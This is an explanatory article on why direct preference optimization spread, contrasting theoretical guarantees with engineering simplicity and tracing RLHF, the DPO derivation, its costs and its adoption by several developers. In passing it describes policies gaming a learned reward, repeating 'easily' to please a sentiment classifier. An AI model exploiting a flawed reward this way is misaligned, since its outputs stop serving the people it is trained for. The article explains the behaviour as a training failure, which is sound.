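# Why theoretically derived alignment methods get adopted: simplicity versus guarantees

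## How models are trained on preferences, and what counts as a guarantee, simplicity and adoption

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Each judgment yields a preference pair, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses to a prompt.

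Many methods for training on preference pairs come with a mathematical derivation that starts from a stated objective and some assumptions and ends in a training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023 and which other groups were using widely within a year. DPO came with a proof that tied it to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it also removed several of that procedure's parts. Either the proof or the added simplicity could explain its spread. The difference matters to people who work on the theory of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because they should work on better theorems if proofs drive adoption, but look for derivations that lead to easier-to-run methods if simplicity does.

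### RLHF in three steps

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI put together most of RLHF for language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the procedure the three-step form that became standard and used it to produce InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

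The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The third step uses a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model.

The second step fits a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine contains 36 preference pairs. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

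P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over the pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

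The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong because it puts every response to a prompt on a single scale. It cannot represent preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it treats disagreement between labelers as noise around a common opinion. The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Any theorem that assumes Bradley-Terry is proven only for labelers whose preferences fit it.

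The third step is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective has two terms:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the dataset, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase reward.

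The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write positive-sounding text without the penalty, it ended up producing strings such as "easily" repeated over and over, which their sentiment classifier rated highly but readers would not want.

The best possible policy for this objective has a known formula. It gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x,y)/β ), which is the reference model's probability scaled up or down according to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula in 2019. In a test where they knew the true reward, they used it to estimate how well the ideal policy would do and compared their trained policies with that estimate. After two million sampled responses, the amount of training in their main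 experiments, a significant gap remained, but longer training closed most of it. The formula later became the starting point for DPO.

### What the third step costs

Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) reports that training this way requires at least four networks in use at once. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the memory each network needs. The estimate depends mostly on whether the network is being trained, since training requires storing gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

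| Network | What it does | Updated during training | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; the model that developers keep | Yes | 18 |
| Critic | Predicts the expected reward, to reduce noise in the updates | Yes | 18 |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | 2 |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 2 |

The total is 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 gigabytes for a model of seven billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needs 18 bytes, and DPO, which keeps the policy and the reference model, needs 20. These figures assume four networks of equal size, but Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters against reward models of only six billion, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. They started the critic from the reward model, so it was also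 small, and dropping it would have saved little memory. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) saved memory differently, by loading one full base model and representing the other three networks as small sets of add-on weights.

PPO takes up time as well as memory. *HetRL* (2025) divides one PPO step into six tasks. The policy generates responses, the reward model, reference model and critic each process them, and then the system updates the policy and the critic. Generation takes the most time because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has to wait for the one before. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68 percent of the running time. With large models, the system also has to rearrange the weights across processors whenever it switches between training and generation. *HybridFlow* (2024), which describes a software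 framework for RLHF, reports shortening that switch by up to 78 seconds for models with 70 billion parameters, so the switch must have taken even longer before.

Removing some parts of the system therefore saves much more time than removing others. On one node of eight processors, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured a median PPO step of 582 seconds, including 151 seconds spent updating the critic; a variant with a frozen critic took 421 seconds. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares the methods in general terms and finds that removing the critic leaves the slow token-by-token generation in place. DPO has no generation inside its training loop, so its compute needs are close to those of supervised fine-tuning. In its basic form, DPO is trained offline, on a fixed set of responses, while PPO is trained online, on responses that the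 policy produces as it learns.

RLHF runs are also hard to get working. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated failed runs, sensitivity to settings, and trial and error costly enough to keep researchers from attempting RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports running PPO from three random starting points and keeping the best model, and found training unstable with batches of both 128 and 2,048 examples. Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference model. They also once flipped the sign of the reward by accident. The same bug flipped the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote fluent English, but it learned to write only sexually explicit text because labelers had been told to rate such text very low. The researchers were asleep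 during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

Engineering simplicity here means having fewer networks, training stages, sampling loops or sensitive settings. A method can be simpler in one of these ways but not the others, so it matters which parts each method removes.

Developers were also trading performance for simplicity before DPO existed. Ziegler and colleagues at first collected human labels continuously while the policy trained. This gave their best results for summarization, but it also produced a distributed system in which a bug in any one task stopped everything. They concluded that collecting labels in separate batches was the right compromise. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone, and neither team based its choice on a theorem.

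### What theory can supply

People who call a method "theoretically grounded" may mean any of four things, and the differences matter when judging whether theory helped the method spread.

One kind of guarantee is an equivalence, a proof that two procedures have the same solution under stated assumptions. DPO's central result, for example, is that given the Bradley-Terry model and enough data, the policy that minimises DPO's loss also maximises the RLHF objective. An equivalent procedure keeps the flaws of the original. If the reward model would have learned to favour long answers, the equivalent procedure favours them too. An equivalence also does not establish that training will reach the shared solution. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues measured is a reminder that the policy at the end of a run can differ from the theoretical optimum.

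A guarantee is a proved statement about the result of training, such as that the procedure reaches an optimum, or that the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount that shrinks as the data grow. Like an equivalence, it holds only under its assumptions. But a guarantee addresses how bad the outcome can be, which a cautious developer would want to know, while an equivalence addresses only whether one procedure can replace another. DPO's result is near the border between the two because it describes an optimum but does not bound the error with a finite dataset.

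Theory can also explain why a method fails or why part of it is unnecessary. In PPO, the critic reduces noise in the updates but introduces some bias, which is a sensible trade when a policy starts from random behaviour. A language model that has been through pretraining and fine-tuning already concentrates its probability on a few plausible next tokens. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this left little noise to remove, so the bias only did harm. In their experiments, reward fell steadily as they moved the relevant setting towards less noise and more bias. PPO's limit on the size of updates took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. They went back to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from 1992, and report that it beat PPO by between 3.2 and 20.3 percent in win rate across their models and datasets. Their argument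 identified what they could remove, but they had to run the comparison to find out whether the result would be better.

Finally, a derivation can lead to a new loss. A researcher changes one assumption in an existing derivation, works through the algebra, and arrives at a formula that nobody would have written down otherwise. The formula may work well even where the assumptions behind it are false. In that case, the derivation was useful for discovering the formula, but users lose nothing by ignoring the proof.

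### Four explanations of why methods spread

Simplicity and guarantees are two possible explanations for why developers adopt a method. Developers might instead look only at results, without caring about a method's proofs or parts, or they might care about proofs in a less direct way. Each of these four explanations leads to different expectations.

1. Guarantees drive adoption. A method with a stronger proof should then displace one with a weaker proof when the two are equally complex. The most informative cases are changes of a single line to an existing loss, because the better theorem comes at almost no cost in engineering.
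2. Simplicity drives adoption. Methods that remove networks, stages or sampling should spread with or without a proof, and methods that have good proofs but add machinery should stay in the literature.
3. Performance decides. Developers try the candidates and keep whichever gives the best model. A complicated method should then hold its ground for as long as it wins, and a simple or well-proved one should go nowhere if it loses.
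4. The derivation matters because it makes people trust a simplification. Of two equally simple methods with similar results, the one with a derivation should spread further. Strengthening the theorem afterwards should add little, since the first version had already done the persuading.

Theory plays some part in both the first and fourth explanations, and we can tell them apart by looking at what happens when someone improves a proof. The second and third are harder to tell apart, because simplicity can improve performance through tuning. A method that takes less compute allows more attempts on the same budget, and more attempts usually produce a better final model. The results from Ahmadian and colleagues are likewise ambiguous, since the method they favour has fewer parts than PPO and also scored higher, so either explanation could account for a developer adopting it.

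Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, several months after publication, and that this changed when people found that it needed much lower learning rates (a setting for the size of each training update). DPO's proof and the number of networks it required were the same in October as in May, but its results had improved. Lambert took part in these events and has a stake in the story, but if his account is right, acceptable performance was at least a condition for DPO's spread, whatever made people want to try it.

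Lambert also gives evidence that simplicity is not a complete explanation. Reinforcement learning needs far more infrastructure than DPO, yet he reports that it has continued to prevail in leading models, although he concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify. Direct alignment algorithms, including DPO, train on preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert judges the choice among these algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data. If he is right, performance can explain how developers choose between DPO and reinforcement learning, but it explains little about why they choose DPO over its close relatives. Comparing DPO with those relatives is therefore the best test of the other three explanations.

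Habit also affects which methods get adopted. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute PPO's standing partly to its use in the early, influential papers on RLHF, and Lambert remarks in connection with a forerunner of DPO that the reasons for a method's adoption are always hard to untangle. A later method has to compete with existing code, tested settings and colleagues who know the older one. So if a successor with stronger proofs fails to catch on, that doesn't necessarily mean nobody cared about the proofs. Comparisons between methods that appeared at about the same time are better evidence of whether proofs matter.

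### What the public record of adoption leaves out

Adoption here means documented use in models trained by people other than the method's inventors. Citations and implementations in software libraries do not count, since a method can have both without anyone relying on it. The evidence comes from developers' published training reports, released models that come with their training code or a description of it, and developers' stated reasons for their choices.

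Reports and released models are good evidence of which methods developers use, but poor evidence of why they chose them. A developer who writes that a method was "simple and stable" may be giving the actual reason for the choice or justifying it afterwards. A citation to the original paper doesn't show that anyone on the team considered its theorem. Stated reasons are still some evidence, especially when a team describes alternatives it tried and dropped.

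Developers also rarely use only one method. Lambert describes how InstructGPT's three steps gave way to recipes with many rounds. Tülu 3, an openly documented project from the Allen Institute for AI, used supervised fine-tuning, then training on about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Such a model counts as adoption of more than one kind of method, and a developer who uses DPO for one stage has not necessarily rejected reinforcement learning.

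The larger difficulty is secrecy. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training since then. A method's absence from the published record is therefore weak evidence that leading laboratories do not use it.

The gap also biases the published evidence. Much of the detailed documentation comes from open projects, and Lambert notes that such groups could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on preference data. Groups with limited budgets have good reason to value a method that halves their memory needs, so a count of published cases probably overstates how much simplicity matters to developers in general. The count may also understate how much guarantees matter, because the companies with the most capable models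 have the most to lose from a training failure and publish the least about how they train.

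## Direct preference optimization: the derivation, the parts it removed and who used it

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived its loss from the RLHF objective and the formula for that objective's best policy, both from earlier work. The new step was to solve the formula for the reward, which made a separate reward model unnecessary.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss

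Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over responses that the policy writes, so a single average can hold them:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing r/β as the logarithm of e^(r/β) then puts everything inside one logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x,y)/β ) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses don't add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, which statisticians call the partition function, solves the problem:

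Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x,y)/β )

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π\* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the KL term matters. That term reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*.

Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. PPO approaches π\* by trial and error without ever computing Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides of the formula and rearranged it to give the reward:

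r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( β · log( π\*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β · log( π\*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

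A language model can compute every probability on the right-hand side. The last step is to put the policy in the place of π\* and adjust its weights until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

−log σ( β · log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β · log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

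The quantity β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) replaces the reward model's score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but that model is the policy itself.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β is 1. The reference model's probabilities and the rewards determine everything else:

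| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Best policy | Log of best policy / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column adds up to 3.137, which is Z(x), and dividing each entry by that sum gives the best policy. It favours C but keeps A almost as likely, because A started out much more probable. On the RLHF objective this policy scores 1.143, while the unchanged reference model scores 0.9. A policy that always answers C scores 0.391, because the KL penalty takes 1.609 from its reward of 2. With β lowered to 0.1, the best policy would choose C more than 99.9 percent of the time.

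The log-ratios of A and B differ by −0.143 − (−1.143) = 1, which is also the difference between their rewards. Each log-ratio is lower than the corresponding reward by log Z(x), which is 1.143. The two models' probabilities are therefore enough to recover the difference in reward between A and B, but not the rewards themselves. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference to predict that labelers will prefer A to B about 73 percent of the time.

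The gradient of the loss shows how training reaches this point. For each pair, it moves the policy's weights in the direction

β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · ( ∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The final bracket makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in the middle is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is large when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

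Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. When response A's implicit reward is 1 higher than response B's, pairs in which A won have a weight of about 0.27 and pairs in which B won have a weight of about 0.73. If labelers prefer A 73 percent of the time, the updates from the two kinds of pair then cancel out, and the gap stays at 1. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the probability of a chosen response can fall during training, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

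Rafailov and colleagues also tried a rule without the weighting, which just raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. On a summarization task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A researcher working from intuition might well have tried that rule first, so the derivation helped to find a loss that works. A researcher could also have found that loss without the derivation, because the ordinary loss for reward models already weights pairs in the same way.

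The paper's main theorem shows that, after this substitution, DPO can still represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. Two reward functions are interchangeable if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. If β is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each set of interchangeable reward functions contains exactly one that has the form of DPO's implicit reward. The theorem assumes that the policy can take any distribution, and it doesn't help a developer choose a learning rate or decide which preference pairs to collect.

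### The code and the parts that disappear

A developer who has the total log-probability of each response under both models can write the loss in three lines of Python:

```
policy_gap = policy_logp_chosen - policy_logp_rejected
reference_gap = reference_logp_chosen - reference_logp_rejected
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)).mean()
```

Supervised fine-tuning software already calculates such log-probabilities, so a team can add DPO to an existing training program with little work. The table compares the rest of the DPO system with RLHF using PPO.

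| Part of RLHF with PPO | What happens to it in DPO |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Stays |
| Preference pairs | Stay |
| Reward model and its training stage | Disappear; the policy supplies the implicit reward |
| Critic | Disappears |
| Sampling of responses during training | Disappears; training reuses the fixed pairs |
| Reference model | Stays, but developers can run it over the data once and store the results |
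| β | Stays, as part of the loss |

Lambert estimates that storing the reference model's results in advance cuts peak memory by about half. The byte counts in the previous section imply a much smaller saving when developers train all the weights, since the reference model accounts for only 2 of the 20 bytes per parameter.

Removing the reward model also limits which prompts can be used for training. PPO can use a reward model to score responses to new, unlabeled prompts, while DPO in its basic form learns only from prompts that come with a preference pair.

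### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. In the sentiment task, which tested the mathematics most closely, a version of GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method did on the RLHF objective itself. They made six preference pairs for each of 25,000 openings and completed 22 training runs across the methods, varying how far the policy could move from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL distance, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

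DPO did better in these runs because it came closer to the optimum. The equivalence cannot explain this, since both methods have the same optimum.

The researchers trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent. At higher temperatures, PPO's results got much worse, while DPO's declined less. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time, although two raters looking at the same pair agreed only 65 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time and PPO's 26 percent.

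The dialogue task used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 170,000 conversations that the AI company Anthropic had released. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 judged better than the chosen responses in the dataset. It also did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This task most resembled a chatbot, but it had the weakest comparison with PPO because the researchers had no working PPO model. They tried a publicly available one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained base model, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in.

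The results available in May 2023 were promising but came from fairly small models, and the researchers said they had obtained them with almost no tuning. They presented DPO as both theoretically justified and much simpler to implement, and stressed in their conclusion that it lowered the barrier to training on human preferences.

### The first models: Zephyr and Tülu 2

DPO did not catch on immediately. In *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling at the time to reproduce RLHF with open code. Most open models that people called aligned had only been through supervised fine-tuning. For those groups, the realistic alternative to DPO was often no preference training at all, so a method they could get running was attractive even if PPO would have produced a better model.

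Lambert attributes the delay until the autumn to the search for suitable data and settings, particularly low learning rates. The published settings suggest that the data may have been the larger obstacle. Rafailov and colleagues' default learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, and the first well-known DPO model used a peak rate of half that, 5 × 10⁻⁷. Anyone who copied the original default was therefore already close, although the usual rates for supervised fine-tuning would have been much too high.

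That first model was Zephyr, which a team at the AI company Hugging Face released in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. Each prompt came with four responses from various language models, all rated by GPT-4. The team used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

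The Zephyr team used DPO for practical reasons. It needed no sampling during training, and their data needed no human annotation. Experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times the size and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. Because the two models had different starting points and different data, the scores show that DPO could be part of an effective training process but not how much it contributed.

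Tunstall and colleagues gave a short version of the derivation before remarking that the loss implies a simple training procedure. Their printed formula for the reward mistakenly omits a logarithm. This did not affect the model, because training uses the formula for the loss, which includes its logarithms.

The Zephyr team also departed from the setting Rafailov and colleagues described, in which the pairs come from the reference model or something close to it. Most of UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, and GPT-4 replaced human labelers. The team evaluated Zephyr for helpfulness and said they had not considered safety. They also found that they still needed supervised fine-tuning from the old procedure, because a model that skipped it learned nothing useful from the preference data.

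Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed in November. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) list several alternatives to PPO and say they used DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". They copied Zephyr's data and settings, including the learning rate, which they say was necessary for stable training. To their surprise, the same settings worked for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest run took about seven days on 512 processor cores and was, by their account, the first stable use of DPO at that size.

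The benefits were uneven. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of an older model, the 70-billion-parameter version's score rose from 86.6 to 95.1 percent. On a test of question answering in several languages, its score fell from 53.6 to 35.8 percent, and its average across seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose slightly. These results were still attractive to developers who wanted a better chat assistant and had no working PPO system.

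Zephyr and Tülu 2 are not fully independent cases, because Lambert co-wrote both papers and the Tülu team deliberately followed Zephyr's recipe. They are better evidence that one workable recipe spread than that two groups separately judged DPO on its merits.

### Mistral, Meta and Nvidia

Larger developers soon used DPO as well. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes an instruction-following model that the French company Mistral AI trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The model scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, the best result for any model with openly available weights in December 2023. The description of the training gives no reason for choosing DPO, so it shows that Mistral adopted the method but not why.

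The AI educator Andrew Ng devoted a January 2024 newsletter letter, *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, to DPO and cited Mixtral in it. He writes that the DPO paper made him feel like giving its authors a standing ovation, and he praises both the mathematical insight and the simplification. As he explains it, one can work out which reward function a given language model is best at maximizing, so one network can do the work of two. Ng also mentions that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and he is cautiously optimistic that DPO will have a large influence.

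Ng's letter is good evidence that an elegant derivation attracts attention, and some evidence that a derivation makes people willing to trust a simpler method. But Ng admires the mathematics for what it made unnecessary, and he does not recommend DPO on the grounds that a theorem makes the trained model more reliable. He was also commenting after several models had already used DPO, so his praise could only have influenced later adopters.

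Meta's choice is more informative because the company had the resources to run either method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers models of up to 405 billion parameters, reports that Meta's researchers also explored PPO. They found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of how well a model follows precise instructions. Meta applied DPO over several rounds, mostly using recent preference data collected from the best models of the previous round, so its data stayed closer to the model being trained than Zephyr's did.

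Meta's engineers also left special formatting tokens, such as end-of-response markers, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss was pushing their probabilities up and down at the same time, which the team suspected made training unstable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that Meta included a term that rewards the model for giving high probability to the chosen response. The equivalence proof does not cover the modified loss, because its log-ratios and minimum differ from those in the derivation. Meta accepted this in return for more stable training. It also used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times Zephyr's, so the very low rates were evidently not necessary in every setting.

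According to the survey, Alibaba also used DPO, for Qwen2, and both Meta and Alibaba confirmed that DPO takes less compute than PPO, is more stable, and does better on instruction following and safety. Meta's own explanation of its choice is narrower. It mentions compute and performance, with instruction following as the main example. Readers who rely on surveys for developers' motives may therefore think the developers endorsed DPO more strongly than they did.

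According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model first with DPO and then with three rounds of its own method, reward-aware preference optimization. The report criticizes DPO for trying to widen the gap in implicit reward between two responses regardless of how much they differ in quality. The policy therefore learns to avoid the rejected response even when it is nearly as good as the chosen one. Nvidia's method instead trains that gap to match the difference between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model.

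Nvidia therefore kept a reward model, which it used to label most of the preference pairs and to select good examples for the DPO stage. DPO let the company train without a critic and without sampling responses inside the training loop, but at this scale the attraction cannot have been the full simplification described in the original paper.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, DPO had often become one stage among several. It supplied the preference-training stage of the Tülu 3 recipe described earlier, and *Tulu 3* (2024) lists a released DPO version at each size from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Lambert's lecture gives four later examples of models with a DPO stage:

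- SmolLM3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025), both open models, used DPO on examples of written-out reasoning after supervised fine-tuning.
- LFM2 (November 2025), from the company Liquid AI, used a version of DPO that adjusts for the length of responses. Some of the data was fresh output from the model, and a final stage of reinforcement learning followed.
- Nemotron 3 (December 2025), from Nvidia, combined DPO with a related loss in one offline stage. A reward model that writes out its judgments scored the data.

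The preference data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 is far from what the derivation assumes. According to Lambert, both teams independently took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Which response counts as better depends on which model wrote it, so there are no labelers whose preferences the Bradley-Terry model could describe. The rationale is that the contrast between the two responses teaches the policy more than the quality of either one. Developers kept DPO's loss anyway because it made use of that contrast.

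Developers also still have to find good settings by experiment. The Tülu team was surprised that Zephyr's settings transferred. Three years later, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026) examines how DPO's settings behave as models grow and when it is a mistake to carry them over from one model to another.

Lambert judged in August 2026 that DPO can produce a good, solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well in recipes that draw training data from many teacher models, as Olmo's does. He suggests that most laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO's peak is slightly lower because it depends on a fixed dataset. He offers these ideas as hypotheses about why DPO is seldom mentioned in discussions of the most capable models, whose training is mostly undisclosed.

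If he is right, simplicity matters most to developers who could not otherwise do preference training well, and matters less as budgets grow. Meta doesn't fit that pattern neatly, because it had ample resources in 2024, tried both methods, and reported that the simpler one also performed better. It may have chosen DPO because it worked better at the time, and also because it needed less compute.

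## Earlier methods with similar mathematics or similar simplicity that spread less

DPO started from a formula that was already several years old, and earlier methods had also trained policies on preferences without reinforcement learning. Comparing DPO with this earlier work gives a rough idea of which of its features mattered for its adoption.

### The formula for the best policy

The KL penalty comes from KL-control, a technique that Todorov (2007) and Kappen and colleagues (2012) developed in control theory. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence-generating models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for the best policy in 2019. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) note that Ziegler and colleagues gave no reference or derivation, and supply a proof. Their proof, like the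 derivation given earlier, shows that raising a policy's score on the RLHF objective is the same as moving it closer to the best policy, π\*. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the reference model scored 0.243 less than the best policy, and that gap equals its KL divergence from the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the formula and call it straightforward to derive. The formula also belongs to the control-as-inference framework, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for completeness and describes it as mathematically the same as the standard argument for variational inference, a common way to approximate distributions that are hard to compute. So the first half of DPO's derivation was available to anyone who knew this literature.

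### Generation with distributional control

Knowing the formula for π\* does not give a developer a way to sample from it. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked on this problem for a related distribution. They wanted to control a model's output as a whole, for example by making half of the biographies it writes about women. A reward for single responses cannot express that. Among all distributions that meet the requirement, they looked for the one closest to the original model in KL divergence, which is

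p(y) = π_ref(y) · e^( λ·φ(y) ) / Z

Here φ(y) measures the relevant features. For example, it could be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. λ sets how strongly the features count, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with λ·φ(y) in place of r/β. With distributional control, the developer picks the mix of responses and an algorithm finds the λ that produces it, whereas in RLHF the developer picks β and accepts the resulting mix.

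To find λ, the algorithm samples a large batch of texts from the original model, weights each one by e^( λ·φ(y) ), and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the targets. The next stage is harder, because the policy has to learn to imitate p. Ordinary supervised training on texts drawn from p would do this, but nobody can draw such texts directly. Khalifa and colleagues therefore sampled texts from a substitute distribution q, at first the original model, and corrected for the difference. Each sampled text moves the policy's weights in the direction

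( P(y) / q(y) ) · ∇ log π(y), with P(y) = π_ref(y) · e^( λ·φ(y) )

Whenever the policy has come closer to p than q is, it replaces q, which makes later samples more useful.

These updates can leave out Z, since it rescales all of them by the same amount. But the test for replacing q measures the KL divergence from p, which requires Z. The average of P(y)/q(y) over texts drawn from q equals Z, so the algorithm can estimate Z by sampling more texts.

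The sampling can be very inefficient. In one experiment, every text had to contain the word "amusing", which GPT-2 used in about 6 of every 100,000 texts. Texts without the word had a weight of zero, so at the start of training only about one sampled text in 17,000 affected the policy.

Khalifa and colleagues also noted that Z cancels in the ratio p(y)/p(y′) for two texts, so the ratio can be computed without knowing Z. They made no further use of this cancellation, which DPO depends on, because their inputs were target percentages rather than preference pairs.

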